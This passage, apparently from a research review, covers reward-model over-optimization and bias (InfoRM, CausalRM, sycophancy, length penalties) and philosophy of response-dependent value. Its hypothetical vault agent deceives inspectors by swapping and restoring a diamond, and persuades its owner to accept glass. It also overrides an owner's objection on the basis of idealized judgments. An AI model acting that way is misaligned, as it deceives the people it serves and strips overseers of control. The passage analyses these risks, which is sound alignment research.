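| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.1, 13.4 | 29.7, 37.8 | 33.9, 27.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.5, 20.1 | 25.1, 27.3 | 42.1, 18.8 |

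InfoRM easily beat an ordinary reward model used without any penalty. On helpfulness it also beat one with the usual divergence penalty, winning 62% to 71% of comparisons. But on harmlessness, InfoRM with compression alone lost slightly more often than it won for two of the four base models. That changed when Miao and colleagues added the distance penalty.

Compression helped InfoRM predict preferences mainly on data from outside its training sources. On new comparisons from the two training sources, InfoRM was only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary reward model, averaged over the four base models. On four other benchmarks, it was more accurate in all 16 combinations of base model and benchmark, by an average of 2.0 points. This suggests that InfoRM learned fewer patterns specific to the training data than the ordinary models did.

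### Factored and sparse reward models

Yang and colleagues argue that a reward model should separate the features that matter from those that don't. Their method, CausalRM, splits the embedding into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and the scoring head receives only the causal part. A second head learns to predict the preference from the non-causal part, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. A third network reconstructs the whole embedding from the two parts, which keeps the encoder from discarding information.

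They tested it on mathematics problems, where a correct final answer provides an independent check. The first two columns of numbers give the reward models' accuracy on pairs of solutions, and the other two give the accuracy of the language models trained with them.

| Reward model | Pairs, training datasets | Pairs, other datasets | Final answers, training datasets | Final answers, other datasets |
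|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

InfoRM was almost as accurate here as the ordinary reward model on pairs, but the language model trained with it gave far fewer correct answers than before, even as its predicted reward rose. Miao and colleagues' main experiments used chat prompts, so the two papers don't strictly contradict each other, and a rival team may not have found InfoRM's best settings. Still, a compressed summary of preferences isn't safe to optimize just because it predicts preferences well. GoalRM, an earlier method that doesn't split the embedding the way CausalRM does, reached 72.5% and 88.5% on final answers, which puts CausalRM's advantage in context.

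The term "causal" is too strong for what the training can achieve. The second head removes everything that predicts the label from the non-causal part. If length predicts the label, it therefore belongs in the causal part, whether or not it is related to quality.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) instead describes each response with a list of non-negative factors θ, most of them close to zero. The reward is the sum of these factors, each multiplied by its weight from a second list, Φ, which all responses share. Both lists have prior distributions that favour small values, so a factor needs support from many comparisons to gain much weight.

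With 40,000 training comparisons and a small Gemma model, accuracy rose from 68.8% for the ordinary method to 74.2% on held-out comparisons, and from 64.5% to 72.5% on the RewardBench benchmark. InfoRM scored 71.6% and 71.2% on the same two tests. With 400,000 comparisons, the lead over InfoRM shrank to less than one point on both.

The sparse model also relied less on length. In a set of test pairs where the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.488 for the ordinary model and 0.123 for the sparse one. Two experts compared 50 pairs of responses and preferred those from the language model trained with the sparse reward model 51% of the time, against 31% for those from the original language model. But the original had received no further training, so this doesn't show that the sparse reward model was better than an ordinary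 one would have been.

### Features that the labels don't support

Reward models may respond to a feature because raters do, or they may rely on it more than raters' choices justify. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by rewriting responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each pair of responses, with 100 pairs per feature.

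Four reward models trained on the same public dataset gave the more structured response a higher score 89.5% of the time. The models' choices differed from the majority of people's in only about 15% of cases for structure, but in more than half for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features studied, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

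In the training data, when just one of two responses contained jargon, raters chose that response only 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for list formatting. Applied to each feature separately, Wu and Fischer's formula gives a threshold of β ≈ 129 for keeping the jargon distinction and β ≈ 10 for formatting. A well-compressed summary would therefore drop jargon long before formatting. The reward models kept both, so their scores were not minimal summaries of the labels.

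Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including some of the strongest available.

- **Length:** An older model scored wordy answers too highly. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to prevent this, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.
- **Confidence:** Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models gave higher scores to wrong answers stated directly than to the same answers with a hedge.
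- **Agreement:** When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues counted only questions that the model got right without the suggestion.
- **Position:** All five favoured some positions in a list of answers over others.
- **Style:** Scores were weakly correlated with how typical a response was of particular language models.

The result for agreement is especially relevant to truths that raters can't check. The reward models had enough information to identify the right answer, but a user's opinion outweighed it. Some of that information must come from pretraining, so inherited features can help as well as harm. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Yang and colleagues' ordinary reward model chose the true answer in 58.5% of pairs and CausalRM in 66.2%. Neither is close to reliable. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can also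 make errors harder for evaluators to spot.

Fein and colleagues reduced some biases by deleting directions from the embeddings. To find a direction representing uncertainty, they averaged the embeddings of answers with a hedge and subtracted the average for the same answers without one. Deleting that direction from every embedding reduced the bias and left average benchmark accuracy at 70.1%. Doing the same for length lowered accuracy only to 69.3%. Predicting preferences evidently did not require everything in those directions. Agreement with the user was harder to remove, because weakening it also made the models less likely to accept correct suggestions.

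### Biases that raters really have

If raters favour longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so a sufficient statistic has to distinguish responses that differ only in length. The same is true of anything else that influences the label, because the label is what the statistic must predict.

A minimal summary can make such a bias impossible to correct afterwards. Suppose raters score an answer by its quality plus half a point for every 100 words. A 100-word answer with quality 2 and a 300-word answer with quality 1 both get 2.5, so they belong in the same cell. Someone who has only the cell can't later subtract the effect of length. The surplus information from pretraining is useful here, because the original embedding probably still contains the length, which is why Fein and colleagues had something to delete.

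Miao and colleagues report that InfoRM led to much shorter responses, and argue that detail can matter to people while sheer length does not. That would explain the result if raters wanted detail and length was only a proxy for it. Length would then add no information about raters' preferences beyond what detail already provides, so the bottleneck could drop it. The explanation fails if raters reward length for its own sake.

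How strongly raters favor longer responses seems to vary. *JudgmentBench* (2026) found that about 66% of raters' above-chance preference for higher-quality outputs was associated with length, but warns that better answers may tend to be longer. In the dataset examined by *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government project that collects people's preferences between chatbots, treats many effects of length and formatting as real tendencies in human judgment rather than labelling mistakes.

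An experiment by Yang and colleagues seems to show compression removing a bias in the labels. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones, then trained reward models on the altered data. At test time the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected responses. Training on the altered data instead of the unaltered data lowered average accuracy on the original datasets' test pairs by 11.4 points for the ordinary reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM.

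But the phrase predicted the training labels very well. Choosing whichever response had it, and guessing when both or neither did, would have matched 80% of the labels, which is better than any of the reward models did on unaltered dialogue. A summary that kept exactly what predicted the labels would have kept the phrase before almost anything else. InfoRM and CausalRM did well on this test because they relied on the phrase less than their training data justified. Their objectives did not treat the phrase as irrelevant, so the lower reliance may have come from the added noise or other details of training.

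A bottleneck with a low enough β can drop a real bias from the summary if the bias is weak. But it could also drop information about a subtle factual error that only a few raters notice before it drops a widespread taste for lists.

### Correcting a bias from outside the labels

Removing a bias that raters share requires information that the labels lack. Fein and colleagues supplied it by naming the unwanted feature and constructing pairs that differed in it. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs that marked the response with an exaggerated feature as worse. This reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% of cases.

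Naming a feature doesn't guarantee that correcting for it will work. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a strong reward model and penalized each token in its responses. The table compares the results with no penalty and with their largest penalty.

| Measure | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
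| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Adding a length penalty to reinforcement learning shortened the responses but made the model more confident and less accurate. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning changed neither confidence nor accuracy. One plausible reason is that hedges add length and reward models tend to score them badly, so the model can easily shorten an answer and still score well by dropping them.

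Here the correction caused the damage, under only moderate optimization. Early studies of over-optimization instead examined what happens when training optimizes a language model too strongly against one fixed reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can show whether such a correction worked. They construct four cases that have the same test data, true reward, reward model and correction but start from different language models. After optimization, the correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds but strengthens another bias in the second, makes things worse by shifting to another bias in the third, and removes something useful in the fourth. Every test score is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true reward.

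To tell the cases apart, researchers have to examine what the language model writes after training and measure features other than the corrected one. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods and found that none had been reported with enough of this evidence. Even the recommended check covers only the features that someone thought to measure.

### The same judgments with a different base model

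Most of these experiments keep the base model fixed and change the data or the training method. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, instead changed the base model, which is closer to an agent adopting a new world model. They looked at which one-word answers scored highest with ten leading reward models, built on either Llama or Gemma, for questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

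Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based ones gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". In an earlier comparison of two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences, the Llama-based model ranked "Freedom" first and the Gemma-based model ranked "Love" first. The pretrained language models already showed this difference in the probabilities they gave to the words.

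Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models, using the same comparisons and settings for each base model. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. With about 100,000 comparisons, the final gap was small, but a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both. Another team used a training method that preserves more of the original language model, and their models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

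The base model affects a reward model's scores because the comparisons don't fully determine them. For example, few people rating chatbot responses are likely to have compared "love" with "freedom" as one-word answers. When the labels don't settle a question, the reward model's scores depend on associations from pretraining. The labels also didn't settle the choice between "diamond" and "any stone" in the vault example.

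Training a new scoring head on stored human comparisons is a practical way to carry values to a new model. Because the old and new reward models both learn to predict the same human choices, they should agree wherever those choices are plentiful and clear, even where the choices are biased.

The base models in this experiment all learned from human writing, and they differ from one another much less than classical physics differs from quantum physics. None had to score a kind of outcome that the raters could not have imagined. If an agent's stored comparisons include no glass replicas, a reward model retrained on them will still score glass replicas, but the score will depend on what the new base model associates with glass.

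## Does defining value by judgment make the translation circular?

So far, human judgments have served as evidence about values that don't depend on those judgments. The diamond in the vault was worth 1 and the replica 0 before anyone had looked at either. But someone could hold that whatever people judge to be good is good. A summary that predicts people's judgments would then keep all the information about value. This may be circular because it defines value in terms of judgments about value, so an agent might need to know what is valuable before it could start translating.

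The question goes back to Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an act is pious if and only if the gods love it. Socrates thinks the gods love pious acts because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks acts are pious because the gods love them. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls this a disagreement about the order of determination. Statistics can't settle it, because on both views piety and the gods' love always occur together, so a summary that predicts one also predicts the other.

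### Response-dependence

Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in a symposium, Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). In the definition that Yates quotes in *Response-Dependence* (2008), a response-dependent concept has a "conceptual dependence on or interdependence with concepts of our responses in certain specified conditions". "Funny" and "nauseating" are plausible examples. Wright expresses the link between a concept F and people's judgments in what he calls a basic equation:

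x is F ↔ a person would judge that x is F, under conditions C.

Socrates could accept an equation of this form as easily as Euthyphro could, so it doesn't by itself show that F is response-dependent.

It also matters whether the claim is about a concept or a property. Water and H₂O are the same property, but someone can have the concept of water without having heard of hydrogen. Similarly, people's responses might be essential to the concept of red even if redness is an ordinary physical property. *Response-Dependence Theories* (Pettit, 2005) describes two theories that differ on this point. In one, redness is the disposition to look red under suitable conditions. In the other, "red" may refer to something like the way a surface reflects light, and people's responses explain only how the word came to refer to it.

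Yates thinks response-dependence is best understood as a claim about properties. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) describes accounts of this kind that identify wrongness with the disposition to produce certain responses in certain beings under certain conditions.

The two theories can differ on whether a replica is a good stone. If a good stone is just one that is disposed to win approval, a replica that reliably wins approval is a good stone. But if approval only helped people pick out a kind of stone to call good, the replica may not be of that kind.

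### Wright's four conditions

Wright proposed four conditions for deciding whether judgments determine which things are F or only track it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains them, they are:

- A priority: anyone who has the concept can know that the equation is true by reflecting on it, without investigating the world.
- Substantiality: the conditions C have real content. "Whatever it takes to judge correctly" would make the equation trivially true of anything.
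- Independence: C doesn't assume any facts about which things are F.
- Extremality: the best explanation of why the equation meets the other three conditions is that judgments determine which things are F.

Wright thinks colour meets all four. An attentive observer with normal eyesight looks at the object in ordinary light, such as the light outdoors and out of shadow at noon on a cloudy summer's day. One can describe these conditions without saying what colour anything is. Anyone who understands "red" knows that red things look red under them.

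Shape differs because judging whether something is pear-shaped requires looking at it from several sides, so C must require that its shape stays the same in the meantime. That assumes it already has a shape, which violates independence. Wright suggests avoiding this by having several people look from different sides at once, but the a priori requirement is still not met. People can measure the sides and angles of a square, and they trust the measurements over how it looks. They know only from experience that careful looking usually agrees with careful measuring.

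Pain shows why Wright needs extremality. People who have the concept of pain can hardly be wrong about whether they are in pain, so the equation for pain meets the other three conditions. But their judgments are reliable because they are directly aware of pain, and judging that they are in pain doesn't create it.

By these standards, being a diamond is like having a shape. A piece of glass is still glass even if everyone who looks at it thinks it is a diamond, and a hardness test can correct them. Whether a diamond is worth having might still depend on judgment.

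Wright considers the moral judgment that Jones's remark was culpably insensitive. A good judge would examine Jones's motives and the remark's foreseeable consequences, make no factual or logical mistakes, and consider everything morally relevant. The judge would also need the right moral principles or sentiments. That requirement violates independence, because it assumes facts about which acts are wrong. It also violates substantiality, because it comes close to requiring a judge who gets the answer right.

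An object's shape is bound up with its other physical properties, and there are causal explanations of how people perceive it. Wright sees no comparable explanation of how people would detect moral value, so he doesn't class moral value with shape, and he concludes that comparing it with colour and shape doesn't help to explain it.

The vault owner's wish for a diamond may fit Wright's account of intention better. He argues that people's judgments about their own intentions help determine what those intentions are. He assumes by default that people are honest with themselves, though conflicting behaviour can overturn this assumption. He doesn't make the absence of self-deception a condition, because ruling out every form of it would violate substantiality.

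Extending this to wants goes a step beyond Wright but seems reasonable. An owner who says they want a diamond would then want one, unless their behaviour suggested otherwise. This may be enough for an agent that guards one person's vault, but not for one whose choices affect many people, because what each of them wants doesn't settle how the agent should treat them.

### The chameleon

Setting up the right conditions for a judgment can change the thing being judged. Suppose a red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room. Someone has to turn on the light to judge its colour, but the chameleon then turns green to match the carpet. A person would judge it green under good conditions, so the basic equation wrongly implies that it wasn't red in the dark.

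Wright's solution is to move the conditions to the front, which gives what he calls a provisional equation:

if conditions C hold, then (x is F ↔ a person judges that x is F).

This compares the chameleon's colour in the light with a judgment made in the light.

An agent could exploit the basic equation in the same way. Suppose it rents out the diamond and leaves glass in the vault, but puts the diamond back whenever an inspector comes. Under the basic equation, the vault counts as in good order even while it contains glass, because anyone who inspected it would find a diamond. A good situation can also count as bad. People may value a wilderness because nobody goes there, and sending a judge would spoil it.

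The provisional equation avoids both mistakes, but it implies nothing about anything outside conditions C. Between inspections, the equation is true whatever value the glass has. This is a serious gap for an agent choosing among plans, because nobody will ever judge most of the outcomes it considers.

The agent could fill the gap by giving an uninspected outcome the same value as a similar one that someone has judged. The glass left in the vault would get the value of a stone that the owner had examined and recognized as glass. But the agent must then decide which similarities matter. If it compares stones by how they look on camera, it will again treat the glass as diamond.

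### The definitional circle

The simplest charge of circularity is that "good" appears in its own definition. Yates compares two equations. In one, a thing is good if people would approve of it under the right conditions. In the other, it is good if they would judge it to be good, so only this equation has "good" on both sides.

Yates argues that this circle involves concepts and not facts. On the right-hand side, "good" comes after "judge", so it helps describe a state of mind that people can be in whether or not the thing is good. But he acknowledges that it then becomes hard to explain how anyone could know such an equation a priori, as Wright's method requires.

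Philosophers who work on circular definitions ask whether one can apply a definition without first finding out whether the thing fits the term being defined. Burgess gives an example in which something is a cow if and only if King Charles believes it is a cow. The definition is absurd, but one can apply it by asking the king, without first checking whether the animal is a cow. If "knows" replaces "believes", the definition is useless for confirming that an animal is a cow. Nobody can know something false, so one would have to check the animal before crediting the king with knowledge.

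A target made of verdicts passes this test, because an agent can predict how often the jeweller will say "real" without knowing which stones are real. Requiring the verdicts to be correct would make the target fail, for the same reason that true value couldn't serve as a target.

The circularity can still cause trouble for the judge. Suppose that for a stone, being good just means being judged good by its owner, and the owner judges it only by asking whether it is good. Then "good" and "not good" are equally consistent answers. The owner needs some other basis for the verdict, such as liking the stone or having a reason to want it.

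Fitting-attitude theories try to provide one. They explain value as what it is fitting to favour, so a person is admirable if they merit admiration, whether or not anyone admires them. This seems to handle the convincing replica well, because the owner's approval of it doesn't fit what the stone really is.

W. D. Ross objected in 1939 that admiring something includes thinking it good. If so, the theory defines a good thing as one worthy of being thought good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes several replies. A. C. Ewing answered that admiration need only involve thoughts about the features that make a thing good. For example, someone can admire a bridge for its long span without also thinking that the bridge is good. Other philosophers accept Ross's objection for value in general but keep the theory for narrower qualities, such as being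 delightful or trustworthy.

John McDowell and David Wiggins accept the circle and argue that it is informative, because neither the value nor the response can be understood alone. Daniel Jacobson, in an earlier version of the encyclopedia's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, finds this more convincing for some concepts than for others. If resentment is anger at a wrong, and a wrong is something that merits resentment, the circle at least helps explain why wrongs move people to act. But approving of something seems to be little more than thinking it good, so defining "good" as what merits approval explains almost nothing.

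Some philosophers have made the definition circular on purpose to solve another problem. If a demon will kill you unless you value a cup of mud, you have an excellent reason to value the mud, but it is still worthless. Raters who earn a bonus for every response they approve have a similar reason to approve bad ones. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen proposed that a thing has value when the properties that make it valuable also give people reasons to favour it. This excludes the demon's threat, which does not make the mud valuable.

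The definition now uses "valuable" outside any description of what someone believes, so it may fail the cow test. A defender can reply that a property may count towards a thing's value without making it valuable. For example, a striking contrast of blue and orange counts in favour of a painting that is too crude to be beautiful. A critic can notice the contrast before deciding whether the painting is good.

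That reply may defend the definition well enough for art critics, but an agent translating its values needs to know which properties count towards value. It can predict verdicts, but if it relies on them alone, it will assign the convincing replica full value. A definition that uses "fitting" or "valuable" can exclude the replica, but the agent doesn't yet know how to apply those words.

### The circle of identification

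Before an agent can predict people's judgments, it has to find the people and their judgments in its new model. "The owner" and "approves" are concepts from the old model, as "diamond" is. If the new model describes only particles and fields, the agent has to work out which patterns are the owner and which events in those patterns are judgments. Matching old concepts to new patterns by what they predict could help if the agent already had a target to predict, but the judgments were supposed to be that target.

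Philosophers have found a similar problem in theories that make facts about the mind depend on judgment. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004), a set of lecture notes, quotes Johnston's argument that a belief can help settle what a concept applies to only if the belief already has some content. Paul Boghossian argues that facts about the content of thoughts can't all depend on judgments about content, because those judgments need content too. Something other than judgment therefore has to settle what people are judging. This means a translating agent can't start by translating judgments.

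The problem may be mild in practice. An agent that discovers atomic nuclei has little reason to change its predictions about what the owner will say at breakfast. It can probably use those predictions to carry over a rough idea of the owner, then refine it later. The difficult cases are those the old idea never covered, such as a recording of the owner's voice, or a statement that an AI system drafted and the owner signed without reading. Someone has to decide whether these count, as with carbon-14 and diamond.

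The designers could avoid interpreting people by defining approval as a fixed signal, such as the press of a particular button. Like the vault's reward signal, it is predictable in both models but easy to fake, for example with a short circuit. The designers could require that the owner press the button while awake, informed and free from threats, but the agent would then have to find the owner and each of these conditions in its new model.

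A compromise is to look for what several traces of a judgment have in common. An owner who really approves of something is likely to show it in what they say, write and pay for. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents may offer a way to find this common factor without naming it in advance.

Suppose approval and disapproval are equally likely beforehand, and each of three traces independently matches the owner's real view 90% of the time. If the only trace observed is a button press signaling approval, approval is 90% likely. If the other two traces show disapproval, approval is 10% likely despite the press. Forging the press alone is therefore not enough to make approval appear likely, though a capable agent might forge all three traces.

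Even a perfect method of finding judgments wouldn't detect a convincing replica. If the replica fools the owner, the owner really does approve of it, so every trace of that judgment will show approval.

### The causal circle

An agent that acts on its translated values may change the judgments those values came from. Simon Blackburn points out that if everyone came to think it permissible to mistreat animals, this wouldn't make it permissible, because "it just means that everybody has deteriorated". If value depends on what people judge later, an agent can create value by changing their minds.

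As before, guarding the diamond costs 0.3 and replacing it with glass costs 0.1. This time the agent replaces it openly and persuades the owner that glass is just as good, which costs another 0.15.

| Plan | Cost | Total by the owner's later judgment | Total by the owner's earlier judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Replace it and persuade the owner | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

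The owner knows that the stone is glass, so better information about the stone wouldn't prevent this. The plan ranks highest under the later judgment because persuading the owner is easier than guarding the diamond.

Later judgments may also fail to settle a value. Suppose the agent paints the vault's wall blue if it rates blue as good, and grey if it rates blue as bad. The owner then judges whether blue is good.

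| How the owner reacts | Verdict on blue if the agent rates it good | Verdict on blue if the agent rates it bad | Ratings that agree with the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes blue regardless | Good | Good | Good |
| Grows fond of the colour they live with | Good | Bad | Either |
| Tires of the colour they live with | Bad | Good | Neither |

The agent's first guess comes true if the owner grows fond of either colour, but no yes-or-no rating is stable if the owner tires of both. Allowing ratings between 0 and 1 helps a little. If the owner's later rating varies continuously with the agent's, there is at least one rating at which the two match. There may be several, though, and the definition doesn't determine which one to use.

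Andrew Reisner raises a related problem for fitting-attitude theories by describing a thing that is valuable only as long as nobody in its world values it. One reply is that it could still be fitting for people in other possible worlds to value it. An agent could similarly rely on judges whom its actions don't affect.

Philosophers often tie a concept to people as they actually are. Wright holds that if everyone became colour-blind, the colours of things need not change, because what matters is how people with their present eyesight would judge them. For an agent, the equivalent is to use judgments people made before it could influence anyone. Its later actions can't change those judgments, so the causal circle disappears, provided the agent can't tamper with the record of them.

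Peter Railton thinks this is the wrong model for value. Yates gives a simplified version of his example, in which future humans reproduce by cloning and no longer care about biological kinship. Ed is a clone of Ethan, but neither knows that they are related. They share a taxi with a stranger called Bill, and Ed would get more out of talking to Bill than to Ethan. If present-day attitudes determine what is good, it may be better for Ed to talk to Ethan, although nothing in Ed's own outlook supports that.

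Railton prefers to treat "good" more like "bitter", in that the same thing can be good for one group and not for another. Yates notes the drawback that cruelty to animals would then be good for any population whose normal members approved of it.

The vault's owner could face the same choice. Suppose the owner reads about conditions in diamond mines and decides, without pressure from the agent, that they would rather have glass. An agent bound by the earlier judgments would keep guarding the diamond. Fixing the date of the judgments protects the owner from manipulation, but it also ignores what they have learned since. To allow learning and exclude manipulation, someone has to decide which changes of mind are improvements, and that is itself a judgment about value.

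### When a replica convinces everyone

Suppose a replica of a diamond convinces everyone who will ever examine it. If people's actual judgments of the replica settle its value, it is exactly as good as the diamond. But a convincing fake has to be worse than the genuine stone, so on this view convincing fakes can't exist. Anyone who calls the replica a fake is therefore relying on some standard beyond those judgments.

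Someone could accept this and say that nothing has gone wrong, since the owner is content and always will be. The owner would probably disagree if asked beforehand. Many people who want a diamond would reject a perfect replica, even if they could never detect it. The owner then makes two actual judgments that conflict, approving of the stone they see and disapproving of being given glass. A theory that bases value on judgment needs a rule for which one counts.

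The response-dependence theorist's best answer is to separate what the stone is from what it is worth. Its composition is a fact like its shape, which people can be wrong about. Its worth to the owner depends on a judgment made with that fact in view:

if the owner knows what x is made of and considers it carefully, then (x is worth having, for the owner ↔ the owner judges that it is).

This seems to meet two of Wright's conditions. Knowing that a stone is glass is a substantial requirement, and it doesn't assume anything about what glass is worth. The circle in the definition is harmless because "worth having" appears inside the owner's judgment. It is less certain that the conditions of a priority and extremality are met, since a tired or depressed owner might know all about a stone and still misjudge what they want.

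On this account, the replica is a fake because the owner approved of it without knowing that it was glass. The standard for their actual verdict is another judgment, the one they would make if they knew. An agent whose model distinguishes glass from diamond can ask the owner about glass directly, as it did after the jeweller's verdict split the cell.

The theorist could instead reply with Pettit's theory of reference, which also avoids an objection that Johnston raised against the disposition theory. People say that a tomato looks red because it is red. If being red is just being disposed to look red, this becomes the empty claim that the tomato is disposed to look red because it is disposed to look red. An owner who approves of a stone because it is good could object in the same way. Peter Menzies and Pettit answer that a disposition can still explain why a thing looks red on a particular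 occasion, and the dispute continues. If "red" refers to a physical property of the tomato, the objection doesn't arise.

In Pettit's account, people who use a word intend to refer to a property they can all recognize. When their impressions conflict, they discount the ones made in conditions that keep them from agreeing on such a property. In the vault example, they would discount verdicts based on the camera alone if those conflict with verdicts based on a hardness test. "Good stone" could come to refer to diamonds in this way, and a later replica would not be a good stone even if it convinced everyone.

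But the agent has to settle which property matters before the replicas arrive. Until then, nobody's impressions conflict over whether that property is "diamond" or "stone that sparkles like this", and both are objective, so the agent would still have to ask the owner which one mattered.

The owner needs only one fact to answer, the composition of the stone, and that fact is easy to name. For outcomes that are harder to understand, someone has to decide what else the judge must know. Requiring the judge to know "everything relevant" isn't enough, because deciding what is relevant can itself be a question of value, so ideal conditions of the kind Smith and David Lewis discuss have to be more specific.

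## Actual or idealized judgments

J_c is the judgment a person would make under conditions c. It is their actual judgment if c describes their real situation, and an idealized judgment if c makes them better informed, more rational or more reflective than they are. The choice of c determines the cells for an agent that has to predict J_c.

Suppose the vault's owner first watches the video, then reads the jeweller's report and approves if it says "real", and finally learns what the vault contains.

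| Conditions c | Cells | Size in bits | Bits about true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner sees only the video | Stone; empty | 0.918 | 0.252 |
| The owner relies on the jeweller's report | Diamond; glass; empty | 1.585 | 0.918 |
| The owner knows what the vault contains | Diamond; glass or empty | 0.918 | 0.918 |

Improving the conditions first adds a cell and then removes one. With the camera picture alone, the glass replica gets the diamond's utility. Adding the jeweller's verdict separates glass from an empty vault, but only because the jeweller sometimes mistakes glass for diamond, and the replica then has no exact match. An owner who knows the contents rejects both glass and an empty vault, so they share one cell, which has the same prediction as the old model's empty vault. Matching by prediction therefore gives the replica a utility of 0, which is correct.

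The last row has the same cells as the true-value target. The agent couldn't use that target because it would already have needed to know what a replica was worth. But how the owner would react on learning that a stone is glass is a fact about the owner, and the agent may be able to predict it from other things the owner has said and done. To do this, the agent needs a definition of c that it can apply and a way to predict judgments that nobody has made.

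### What each idealization corrects

In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth analysed moral statements as claims about how an ideal observer would react. As Campbell (2018) explains in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, this observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal stake, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise an ordinary human being. Knowing the facts prevents mistakes such as taking glass for diamond, and imagining them vividly prevents the observer from neglecting outcomes known only in the abstract. The other traits rule out favouritism, verdicts given in anger or affection, and different verdicts on similar cases.

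Firth left love and compassion out of his ideal observer because he thought they helped a judge only through the knowledge and impartiality that tend to go with them. Campbell prefers an observer who is informed, rational and benevolent, with no more psychology than those traits require, and says this observer has almost nothing in common with Firth's. An agent that predicted the judgments of Firth's observer could therefore keep different distinctions from one that predicted those of Campbell's.

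An impartial observer has no special attachment to one owner's diamond. Peter Railton is interested in what is good for a particular person, so he idealizes that person instead. On his definition, quoted in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011), a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they viewed their situation with full, vivid information and no errors of reasoning. This better-informed self advises the actual person. For example, an owner who knew everything would have no use for a hardness tester, but might well want their ignorant self to buy one.

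David Lewis's contribution to the symposium by Smith and colleagues defines values as what people would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, which for Lewis means the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. Such acquaintance corrects the mistakes of someone who knows the facts but doesn't appreciate them. In Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), for example, Denny knows that $10,000 would save several lives but is inclined to spend it on a grand piano. He would donate it if he pictured those lives vividly.

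An owner who imagines only how it would feel to live with each stone may not distinguish the diamond from a perfect replica, because the two will feel the same. The owner also has to keep in mind that one of them is glass.

Svavarsdóttir (2020) points out in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* that someone can care a great deal about keeping their surroundings spotless while doubting that this has much value. The agent's answer may therefore also depend on whether it predicts what people would care about or what they would call valuable.

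In his paper in the Smith and colleagues symposium, Michael Smith treats an act as right if the person would want to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. One candidate principle is that relieving someone's pain, when you can, is at least somewhat desirable. Smith compares this with the principle that people who want an end should want the means to it. His conditions correct for bad reasoning and for despair, illness or exhaustion, which can leave people unmoved by something they judge worth doing.

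*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a target for an extremely capable AI system, based on idealizing humanity as a whole. According to the LessWrong forum's page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. In a later version, on Arbital's page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the idealized people know everything the AI knows, consider all the arguments, know themselves perfectly and have better self-control. The system acts on what they would want only to the extent that most of them would want the same thing.

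LessWrong illustrates the simplest part of idealizing judgments with Fred, who wants a diamond but doesn't know which of two boxes contains it. Someone who knows it is in box B can work out that Fred really wants box B, whichever box he asks for. What people would want if they had grown up further together is much harder to specify, because growing up together changes the people whose wants the system is predicting.

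### The case for judgments people really make

An agent can record actual judgments and check its predictions against them. If it expects the owner to approve of 80% of this week's stones and the owner approves of 40%, it knows its model is wrong. It can't run this check on a judgment the owner would make only after learning every relevant fact.

Using actual judgments also leaves authority with real people. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that an ideally informed owner would approve of its plan, and the real owner objects. The agent thinks real owners object to 30% of the plans their ideal selves would approve of and to 90% of the others. By Bayes' rule, its confidence falls only to 86%, so it carries on, whereas an agent that aimed at the owner's actual approval would have stopped.

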